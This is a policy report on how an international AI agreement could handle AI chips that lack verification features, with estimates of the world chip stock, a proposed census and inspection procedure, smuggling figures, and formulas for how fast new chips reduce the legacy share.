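# AI chips already in use without verification features: how an international agreement could cover them

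## What chips without verification features are, and why they matter to an agreement

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic that AI models run on, chiefly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Companies and governments run them by the thousand in data centres. States that wanted to limit AI development could agree on rules for using these chips, and several research groups have proposed building functions into the chips that would let one state check another's compliance. No chip on sale has such functions in a form that rival states could rely on. An agreement would therefore have to cover millions of chips that lack reliable verification functions, and the parties would need some other way to deal with them.

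### From chip to cluster

The best-known AI chip is the Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) adapted for data centres. Google designs its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Engineers also call these chips accelerators.

One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so manufacturers mount several in a server, typically eight for the H100, and operators wire the servers together. Google calls a block of TPUs that works as one machine a pod. A cluster is larger still, with thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips joined by a fast network over which they constantly exchange intermediate results. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility of 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container, while 10,000 need about 10 megawatts of power.

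AI chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which equals the peak 8-bit performance of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chips' specifications, and real performance can differ, but it makes it possible to add up the computing power of the whole installed base, meaning all AI chips that have been sold and can still run.

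### What an agreement would have to check

In writing on verification, the "prover" is the party whose compliance is in question, and the "verifier" is the party that checks it. The prover may be a company or a state. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that in an agreement between states, each government may have to be both at once.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts the checks on exported chips into where a chip is, who has it and what it does. The last is much the hardest to check. The same chip can train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers over months of computation, or serve a finished model, which means running it to answer users. An agreement might well forbid some training and allow most serving. An inspector in the room could not tell the two apart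 unaided, because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, a person beside a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

Rules on training usually limit the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In the draft international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. We can roughly estimate how many chips it takes to reach these limits. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 1,000 H100s need about two weeks to reach 10²⁴ operations and 145 days to reach 10²⁵. Reaching 10²⁷ in 145 days takes 100,000 H100s.

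Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that one large run could be split across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. They add that a state trying to hide a run would have good reason to spread it out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing power are what the prover claims, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Good evidence about some chips can confirm how those chips are used, but it does little to rule out undeclared uses of all the others.

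### Built-in verification and ordinary chip security

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most fully described proposal for a built-in feature, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A second, general-purpose processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, where it can read everything that enters or leaves the chip. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys inside, so the device can no longer sign anything. While the enclosure is intact, the guarantee processors in a cluster can combine their records into a single signed statement, for example that a certain model took fewer than a stated number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. The owner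 or a group of states could also load rules for the device to enforce, such as a ban on unlicensed training above some size.

Chips now on sale have security functions that are easy to mistake for verification features. Confidential computing encrypts a customer's data so that others with access to the machine cannot read it. Attestation produces a signed report about a chip's identity and firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. Nvidia offers attestation through a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. A program on the server collects measurements from the GPU, which the GPU signs with a certificate stored on the device. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence also works with H100s, but it offers attestation only on two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Operators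 choose whether to install the software.

If a chip passes the check, its owner knows that it is genuine and that its firmware is unaltered. The check's report does not show whether the chip spent the last month training a forbidden model. The H100 has counters that track operations and network traffic, but they are meant for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary because they can be accessed through firmware.

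Companies that buy attestation want it to work, but under an agreement it would have to withstand a chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and may have help from a state's laboratories. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect most commercial designs to fall short of this standard, because their designers planned for weaker attackers and were rushing to ship, and because buyers can't easily judge how secure the designs are. One weak point is the private key a chip uses to sign its reports. Scher and Thiergart observe that anyone who extracted that key could make the chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

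Even a technically sound report may fail to convince a foreign government if an American company judges it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Nvidia also rejects remote control of its products. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches.

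The present functions are still useful. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), two parties can already use confidential computing to run a test that both have reviewed on a model that only one of them may see, though the Board doubts that the protection would withstand every state. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about developing hardware that would. The optimists estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

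### A new chip can be a legacy chip

In this report, a legacy chip is an AI chip of any age made without the verification features that an agreement relies on. Even a new Blackwell chip is a legacy chip if the agreement depends on sealed guarantee processors. A chip that could prove only its location would satisfy an agreement about where chips are, but would be a legacy chip under an agreement about training.

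Manufacturers will keep making chips without verification features for some time. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for checking compliance with a treaty are the least mature, and repeats an earlier estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and then about four more years to spread widely enough. If the leading firms started now, the first suitable chips would appear in mid-2028 at the earliest.

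Legislation under discussion in the United States would not change this much. The Chip Security Act, which was still under negotiation as part of the annual defence bill in mid-November 2026, would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, starting within a year of enactment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes text that counts periodic audits at the customer's site as such a mechanism, so a seller might comply without altering the chip. The strictest option is a signal that lets others work out the chip's location. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, according to a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, Nvidia's staff told him in private that they could do this. The industry's trade association had called the requirements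 "potentially infeasible". The bill is aimed at smuggling. The mechanisms it requires would not show what a chip computes, and its requirement for exports would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

### How old chips can defeat an agreement

Suppose a state owns computing power equal to one million H100s. New chips with every feature the agreement requires provide 90% of it, and older chips without those features provide the remaining 100,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁷ operations. The new chips' reports are accurate, so the verifier finds no violation. Meanwhile, the state uses the old chips together in other buildings for a single training run. By the calculation above, that run reaches the limit in 145 days, so the state breaks the agreement within five months even though every report the verifier received was accurate.

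Aarne and Petrie note that, besides making unsealed chips in secret, a state could stockpile ones it may legally own and train illegal models on them. They add that this is a danger only if an agreement is meant to limit everyone's AI development. If two states only want assurance about one particular facility, old chips elsewhere don't matter. Most of the limits under discussion, however, are meant to apply to everyone.

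Some of the more hopeful findings in the literature exclude chips already in use without verification features. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that violations using chips inside monitored facilities can be prevented even as limits tighten. Their judgment leaves out legacy chips without built-in security, and it depends on the possibility that equipment outside the chip could do the checking where the chip cannot. They call it an open question whether such equipment can cover every case.

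### Five responses and two tests

Proposals for dealing with legacy chips come down to five responses, and an agreement could combine them.

- The manufacturer can update the chips' firmware or software, adding whatever checks the existing hardware can support.
- The verifier can monitor the chips from outside, with devices that copy network traffic or measure power use; Baker and colleagues regard this as possibly the best way to make existing hardware verifiable.
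- The parties can move chips to supervised sites or withdraw them from use, as in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty under which owners must power off any chips whose use inspectors cannot adequately check.
- They can wait for old chips to wear out or become uneconomic while new ones with verification features take over.
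- They can accept a gap, on the view of Aarne and Petrie that a good inventory could shrink the unaccounted computing power until it mattered no more than other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards.

Judging any of these takes two measurements, both in H100-equivalents. One is the share of total installed computing power that the agreement covers, and the other is the amount left unmonitored, or the remainder. A state with higher coverage can still have a larger remainder. The state in the example has 90 per cent coverage and a remainder of 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁷ operations in five months. A small state with 5,000 H100-equivalents and no coverage would need about eight years for the same run, but it could reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days. Growth also affects the two measurements differently. If the world doubles its computing power and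 every added chip has the right features, the legacy share halves, but the old chips remain as capable as before.

Whether the share or the absolute amount of computing power in these chips matters more depends on where the danger lies. Aarne and Petrie argue that those with the most computing power will stay ahead of those with little and can use their lead for defence, so an agreement need only govern the frontier as it advances. On that view, the share matters more. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that better algorithms keep lowering the computing power needed for a dangerous model, so a fixed stock of these chips becomes more threatening each year. Their concern seems stronger for an agreement that halts development, because complying states would no longer be advancing the frontier and a cheater would need only enough chips to pass it.

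## Counting the chips and sorting them by what they can support

To measure either the share or the remainder, the parties first need to know how many AI chips exist and who has them. Outside estimates of the world total are fairly good, but those for single countries are much worse, and neither kind identifies the buildings an inspector would need to visit. Aarne and Petrie propose a census, a declared and checked inventory of existing chips with their owners and locations, which the parties would then keep up to date as a registry.

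### How a census would work

Aarne and Petrie only outline the census, but they describe the later registry and its inspections in more detail. With some gaps filled in, their proposals give a five-step procedure.

1. The parties agree on which chips to count. The definition in US export controls is a workable start: after its revision in October 2023, buyers who wanted the chips had to smuggle them, because they could no longer get around the rules legally. Aarne and Petrie would set the threshold for registration low, since an entry costs little and makes it easier to extend oversight later if a type of chip proves more dangerous than expected.
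2. Chip makers hand over their sales records, with the model, serial number, date and buyer of each chip. Server manufacturers and distributors have to do the same, because a significant share of Nvidia's hardware, as Epoch AI notes, reaches its final owner through them.
3. Owners declare what they hold at each site, including chips in storage, and list those they have sold or scrapped.
4. Inspectors pick registered chips at random and check that the owner still has them. They also make random visits to data centres to look for clusters that nobody has registered.
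5. The parties compare the lists and investigate the differences.

The random checks in step 4 require relatively few picks. If a fraction *f* of the chips on an owner's list are not where they should be, and inspectors look for *n* chips chosen at random from the list, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% are missing, 300 picks give a 95% chance. If 0.1% are missing, it takes 3,000. The length of the list hardly matters, so a company with a million chips needs about as many checks as one with 50,000. But 0.1% of a million chips is still 1,000 chips, which, if they are H100s, is enough for the two-week run of 10²⁴ operations worked out earlier.

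Random picks from a list also can't turn up chips that were never on it. Site visits can find those chips, as can step 5, more cheaply, by checking that the number of chips each owner bought equals the number in use, in storage, resold and scrapped. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China, describes a case where journalists have in effect already done this. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s, because most seem to be newer Blackwell chips. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did, but under an agreement Megaspeed would have to account for them.

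Inspectors can also compare the number of chips a company has bought with the number it could run. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. According to the indictment, that company had no capacity to store or use so many. Inspectors can check a company's capacity by looking at its electricity use. A Blackwell B200 has a rated power of 1,200 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A company that claims to run 50,000 B200s should therefore be able to point to sites that draw around 120 megawatts when busy.

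### How complete the count could be

Aarne and Petrie expect very high coverage with relatively little effort. A few multinational companies own the vast majority of AI chips and keep them in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls already oblige these companies to keep records.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as the five US "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data-centre operations. By Epoch AI's count, they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so honest declarations from these five companies would account for most of it. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Everyone else owned nearly a quarter, or close to 5 million H100-equivalents. Part of that belonged to xAI, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown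 of the rest, most of which is Nvidia hardware. Most of the effort in a census would probably go into counting these chips.

Aarne and Petrie don't expect perfect coverage. They warn that governments may be able to make companies under their jurisdiction falsify records, and that nobody could conclusively prove that a state has no secret data centres.

How serious this is depends on where the records are. If an American company sells a chip to a Chinese one, the seller's record is in the United States and the buyer's is in China, so a false entry on one side will not match the other. A government with power over both records could make them match. This could happen with the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, or with those Chinese companies buy from Huawei. Google's TPUs do leave records in Taiwan, because Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, orders them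 from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. For chips made and used within one country, the verifier would have to start from the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories and some of the machines in them, and sending inspectors to check that the production lines aren't making unregistered AI chips.

### The world stock

The most detailed public count is Epoch AI's sales database. The table gives sums of its quarterly median estimates from a January 2026 version, in which the data end between September and December 2025, depending on the maker. The ranges are sums of the quarterly 5th and 95th percentiles. This assumes that every quarter's error runs in the same direction, which should make the ranges somewhat wider than they need to be.

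| Chip family | Chips sold (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere (A100, A800) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 5.9 | 4.6 | 3.9–5.5 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.5 | 6.4 | 5.5–7.5 |
| Google TPU | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.2–4.1 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 3.5 | 1.9 | none given |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7–1.4 |
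| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | |

The database starts in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others, so it leaves out older chips, including A100s sold in 2020 and 2021. Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

The number of chips is a poor guide to their computing power. Google had bought about 2.4 million of its small TPU v5e chips, nearly as many as all the Blackwells Nvidia had sold, but the Blackwells had almost 14 times as much computing power in total. Blackwells, H100s and H200s together made up a third of the chips and about 60% of the computing power, so if time is short, a census should begin with them.

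The stock has grown a great deal since. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In May, Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI's database gives about 12.6 million for the middle of 2025, so growth at that rate implies roughly 33 million by the middle of 2026 and around 50 million by the end of the year. Both extrapolations could easily be off by several million. One firmer sign of the pace is that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, while all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025 came to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

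### How Epoch AI gets from revenue to chips

Chip makers rarely publish the number of chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for computing products. It splits this revenue among the chip generations, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each part by an estimated average price.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia had about $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia received between $33,000 and $42,000 per B200. At $37,000 each, that revenue corresponds to about 300,000 chips. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the total is about 750,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips would be 333,000 at the lowest price and 262,000 at the highest. Prices are uncertain because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others in complete servers, and large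 customers pay less.

Epoch AI uses different methods for the other makers' chips. For TPUs, it estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its revenue, then works out a price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Trainium, it relies mainly on a figure Amazon disclosed, and for Huawei on outside analysts' estimates. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Trainium figures.

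There is one good test of the Nvidia model. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. That is close for an outside estimate, but the difference for Blackwell alone could amount to more than a million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's own figure would put Blackwell's computing power slightly above the top of the range in the table. Estimates of this kind are good enough for planning an agreement but not for checking compliance with it, because a gap that size could hide several large clusters.

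Lists of known data centres and supercomputers cover far less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of a public dataset of large AI clusters, estimates that the dataset contained 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. It attributes the dataset's uneven coverage to uneven public reporting. Owners would have to declare the chips that these lists miss.

### Smuggled chips

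The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a black market has grown up in response. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among offers that listed the seller's stock, the average was around 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for single cards. These figures implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

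Epoch AI has since made two estimates of how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The first starts with the roughly 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, allegedly diverted according to court cases and press reports. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may have ended up elsewhere, then scales it up to include undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a possible range of 10 to 80%, and arrives at about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells, which gives about 700,000. Combining the two gives 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

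Earlier estimates are of a similar size. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement provides less support than agreement between independent estimates would, because the ChinaTalk estimate starts from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled the sellers' side of its estimate on CNAS's method.

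Smuggled chips are only about 3% of the world stock but a much larger share of China's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by importing chips legally or making them. Smuggling would raise this to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. The central estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If someone could bring them all together, they could reach 10²⁷ operations in about three weeks at the rate used earlier for training runs.

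Nvidia's records list these chips under buyers who no longer have them. Many of the gaps in a census would therefore be outside China, in the records of companies like Megaspeed, and could be closed only if the current owners declared their chips. Epoch AI points out that selling the chips is not illegal inside China, so owners there have one less reason to stay silent. They might still fear losing their suppliers, so the United States would probably have to promise not to use the declarations to hunt for smugglers.

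### Chips in storage and chips made in China

Sales figures include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI tries to count all chips delivered and ready to install, and says they may take further time to come online, but does not estimate how many are waiting. Stored chips are hard for a verifier to detect because they use no power and give off no heat, so a warehouse full of them looks like any other from outside. Sales records are the best way to learn that they exist, and a declaration that left them out would list fewer chips than had been bought.

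This doesn't work as well for chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after tighter US controls halted Nvidia's official exports. Huawei's chips have no foreign seller whose records a verifier could compare with the owners' declarations. Epoch AI also warns that its ranges for the number of Huawei chips aren't based on a revenue model and that readers shouldn't take them too literally, so the narrow range in the table is misleading. It has since added estimates for Cambricon, another Chinese maker, based on the company's annual report. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and little is known about the country's computing infrastructure.

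Published shares for China vary partly because they measure different things. The figure of just over 5% covers chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. According to a later estimate from customs records, on Epoch AI's page, about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. The ownership figure also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which can be legal. A census that recorded only owners and locations might list those chips under a Malaysian data centre, for example. If an agreement limits what companies may train, the registry should also record who rents the chips.

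### Leaving out consumer graphics cards

Epoch AI's count does not include gaming cards, although some are powerful enough to matter. Aarne and Petrie say Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI than its best data-centre chips and arguably give more performance for the money. They would still leave gaming cards out of the registry.

Their main reason is that large-scale training needs many chips in one place. They think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a leading model on many home computers. A company or state that wanted to use gaming cards would have to collect them, and this would become more obvious as it bought more of the world's supply. There are probably not enough of the cards anyway. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably also notice a data centre full of them. As conditions of the exemption, the parties should make reasonable efforts to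 make the cards less useful in large clusters and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. Inspectors could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers.

This seems right for an agreement that limits large training runs. It is less convincing for preventing misuse of a finished model, because adapting or running one takes much less computing power. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users would still have gaming cards, but expect them to lack access to the internal numbers, or weights, of powerful models if guarantee processors protect those weights. That does not help with models whose developers have published the weights. Registering new gaming cards wouldn't help much either, because recalling the millions already in people's homes would be impractical.

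The census also needs a careful line between consumer and data-centre hardware. For example, Epoch AI leaves Nvidia's L40, a weaker data-centre card, out of its count because there is little information on sales, though one analyst forecast revenue of $2 to 3 billion from it in 2023. A low registration threshold would bring such cards into the census.

### Sorting the chips by their security functions

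The census should record which checks each chip's hardware can support, as well as the chip's owner and location. Four functions matter most. Secure boot prevents a chip from running firmware that its maker has not signed. Rollback protection keeps the owner from reinstalling an older signed version with a known flaw. A unique identity, stored as a secret key inside the chip, lets an inspector tell it from another chip with a copied label. The fourth function is attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report of the firmware it is running, and this report is only as trustworthy as the other three functions.

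The table lists these functions alongside each chip family's share of the computing power sold by late 2025. The attestation entries refer to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. "To confirm" means that the chip may well have the function, but the verifier would need the maker's documents and tests on sample chips before relying on it.

| Chip family | Share of computing power | Unique identity | Attestation | Secure boot and rollback protection |
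|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Not yet on sale | Certificate on the chip | Yes | To confirm |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 35% | Certificate on the chip | Yes | To confirm |
| Nvidia Hopper | 26% | To confirm | Not through this service | To confirm |
| Nvidia Ampere | 2% | To confirm | To confirm | To confirm |
| Google TPU | 17% | To confirm | To confirm | To confirm |
| Amazon Trainium | 10% | To confirm | To confirm | To confirm |
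| AMD Instinct | 6% | To confirm | To confirm | To confirm |
| Huawei Ascend | 4% | To confirm | To confirm | To confirm |

Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin chips in 2026, but Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

How a chip is sorted affects how inspectors can count it. The owner of a Blackwell chip could have it sign a fresh random number sent by the inspectors, which would show that the chip exists and that the owner can still use it. This could replace some of the visits in step 4, although a signature alone doesn't show where the chip is. Blackwells usually come in racks of 72, so inspectors who do visit would have fewer racks to open. For chips without a trusted identity, inspectors would have to read the labels in person.

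## How fast new chip generations outweigh the old stock

A census counts the stock on one date, but the stock keeps growing. Buyers have added AI chips so quickly that more than half of the world's AI computing power is probably less than a year old. If new chips had verification features, this growth would soon reduce the chips without them to a small share of the total. How soon depends on how fast the total grows and how many of the new chips have the features.

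### The basic formula

Suppose that from a certain date, year 0, every new chip carries the features an agreement relies on. Every chip sold before that date is a legacy chip. Let *S* be the computing power of those chips and *G* the factor by which the world's total grows each year. After *t* years the total is *S* × *G*ᵗ, while the legacy chips still amount to *S*. The legacy share is therefore

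*S* ÷ (*S* × *G*ᵗ) = *G*⁻ᵗ.

Because *S* cancels out, an error of several million in the count of existing chips does not change the result. The time it takes for the old stock to fall to a given share is ln(1 ÷ share) ÷ ln *G*. For a share of 10% and *G* = 2.5, that is 2.30 ÷ 0.92, or about two and a half years.

| Years after all new chips carry the features | *G* = 1.5 | *G* = 2.5 | *G* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
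| 1 | 67% | 40% | 33% |
| 2 | 44% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 13% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Time to reach 10% | 5.7 years | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Time to reach 1% | 11.4 years | 5.0 years | 4.2 years |

The formula assumes that old chips run forever. They probably fail or are retired after three to six years, according to Epoch AI, so their true share would be somewhat lower.

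A second simplification has the opposite effect and understates the old stock's share. The formula counts chips when buyers receive them, but installation takes time. Josh You estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. At *G* = 2.5, a one-quarter delay raises the old stock's share of running computing power after two years from 16% to 20%, and a two-quarter delay raises it to 25%.

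The world share can also hide large differences between owners. The computing power that OpenAI uses grew, by You's estimate, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Even if it had kept every chip, those from 2023 would have made up only 6% of its total. But if export controls cut a country off from all new chips, its stock would still be entirely legacy when the world share had fallen to 10%. Parties to an agreement should therefore work out the share for each party as well as for the world.

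Companies can also rent old chips to each other. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. A company's legacy share can therefore rise suddenly without anyone making or buying a chip.

### When some new chips lack the features

It is optimistic to assume that every new chip will have the features. If only a fraction *f* of new computing power has them, the legacy share becomes

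*G*⁻ᵗ + (1 − *f*)(1 − *G*⁻ᵗ).

The first term is the share of the old chips, and the second is the share of newer chips made without the features. Over time the first shrinks towards zero and the second grows towards 1 − *f*, so the legacy share never falls below 1 − *f*. The table shows the effect at *G* = 2.5.

| Years | *f* = 99% | *f* = 95% | *f* = 90% | *f* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 43% | 46% | 64% |
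| 2 | 17% | 20% | 24% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 11% | 16% | 44% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 7.4% | 12% | 42% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 11% | 41% |
| Lowest possible | 1% | 5% | 10% | 40% |

The last column approximates what would happen if only Nvidia adopted the features, since its chips make up just over 60% of the world's computing power in Epoch AI's sales data. If every large maker except Huawei adopted them, *f* would be about 96%, based on Huawei's share of past sales, and the legacy share would level off near 4%.

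Whether *f* is 90% or 99% hardly matters in the first year or two, but it matters a great deal later, especially for the absolute amount of legacy computing power, which keeps growing whenever *f* is below 100%. With *f* at 90% and *G* at 2.5, that amount is almost five times as large after four years as it was in year 0. After about two years and seven months, most of it would be in chips made after the features were supposed to be standard.

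CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), a study of building governance functions into AI chips, gives a reason to expect a high *f*. A few allied countries contain the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those countries would need to coordinate to put the features into all of those chips. The argument is weaker now that Huawei has become China's leading source of AI computing power. In an agreement that includes China, Chinese makers would have to adopt the features too, and the other parties would have to trust chips made entirely within China.

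### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

Some estimates of growth in AI computing power measure growth in sales, meaning how much more computing power makers sold in one period than in the period before. Others measure growth in the stock, meaning all the computing power sold so far. *G* in the formula is growth in the stock.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of Nvidia chips | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3× |
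| World stock | 2022 to late 2025 | 3.3× |
| World stock | 2025 | about 3× |
| World stock | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6× |
| World sales per quarter | 2023 | about 6× |
| World sales per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× |

All of these figures come from Epoch AI. The last one is the source of the finding, in its *Data Insights* of October 2026, that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, which means growing by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, each year.

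Growth in the stock is linked to growth in sales, because the stock's growth factor in any year is 1 plus that year's sales divided by the stock at the start of the year. You's figures imply that the stock was about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 and that sales during the year added about 13.3 million, so the stock tripled. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, they will add about 33 million to a stock of 20 million, making it grow by a factor of 2.7. Another year of the same growth in sales would bring the factor down to 2.6. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at that rate too.

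This makes 2.5 a sensible central value for *G* in the next year or two. You expects roughly two- to threefold annual growth, which would bring the legacy share down to 10% in 2.1 to 3.3 years. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations.

The H100-equivalent is based on peak 8-bit performance, which may understate how fast new chips take over some kinds of work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, chips from before year 0 would provide 22% of it after one year and 5% after two. This is encouraging if an agreement limits how many agents a party can run, but it is less informative about training.

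### How long the growth could last

The table of legacy shares covers up to five years ahead, and the stock is much less certain to keep growing by 2.5 times a year for that long. In You's forecast, worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres approaches $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. The companies leading the construction already spend most of their operating profits on it.

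AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so for sales of computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to grow roughly 1.9-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.3). If spending is $1 trillion in 2027, as You supposes, it would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2030. This estimate may be somewhat too pessimistic, because in recent years sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year while the largest cloud companies' spending grew by only about 70% a year. But 70% annual growth would still bring spending to nearly $5 trillion in 2030. You considers even faster growth, at fourfold a year, feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

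The legacy share would still fall if spending stopped growing. Assume a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with 30 million of them sold during the year. If the features became standard at that point and spending stayed flat, better chips would still raise sales of computing power by 30% a year. The legacy share would then be 56% after one year, 36% after two and 17% after four, and would reach 10% after 5.7 years. Over six years the stock would grow by an average of about 1.5 times a year, so the *G* = 1.5 column in the first table is a fair guide to flat spending. If sales of computing power also stayed flat, at 30 million H100-equivalents a year, the legacy share would take 15 years to reach 10%.

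Negotiators should not rely on the 1% figure at *G* = 2.5, because it requires five more years of growth that nobody can guarantee. The 10% figure is safer because it requires only half as many years. Planning for *G* = 2.5 alone would still be unwise, because an agreement that limits AI development could reduce demand for chips.

### Two earlier changes of generation

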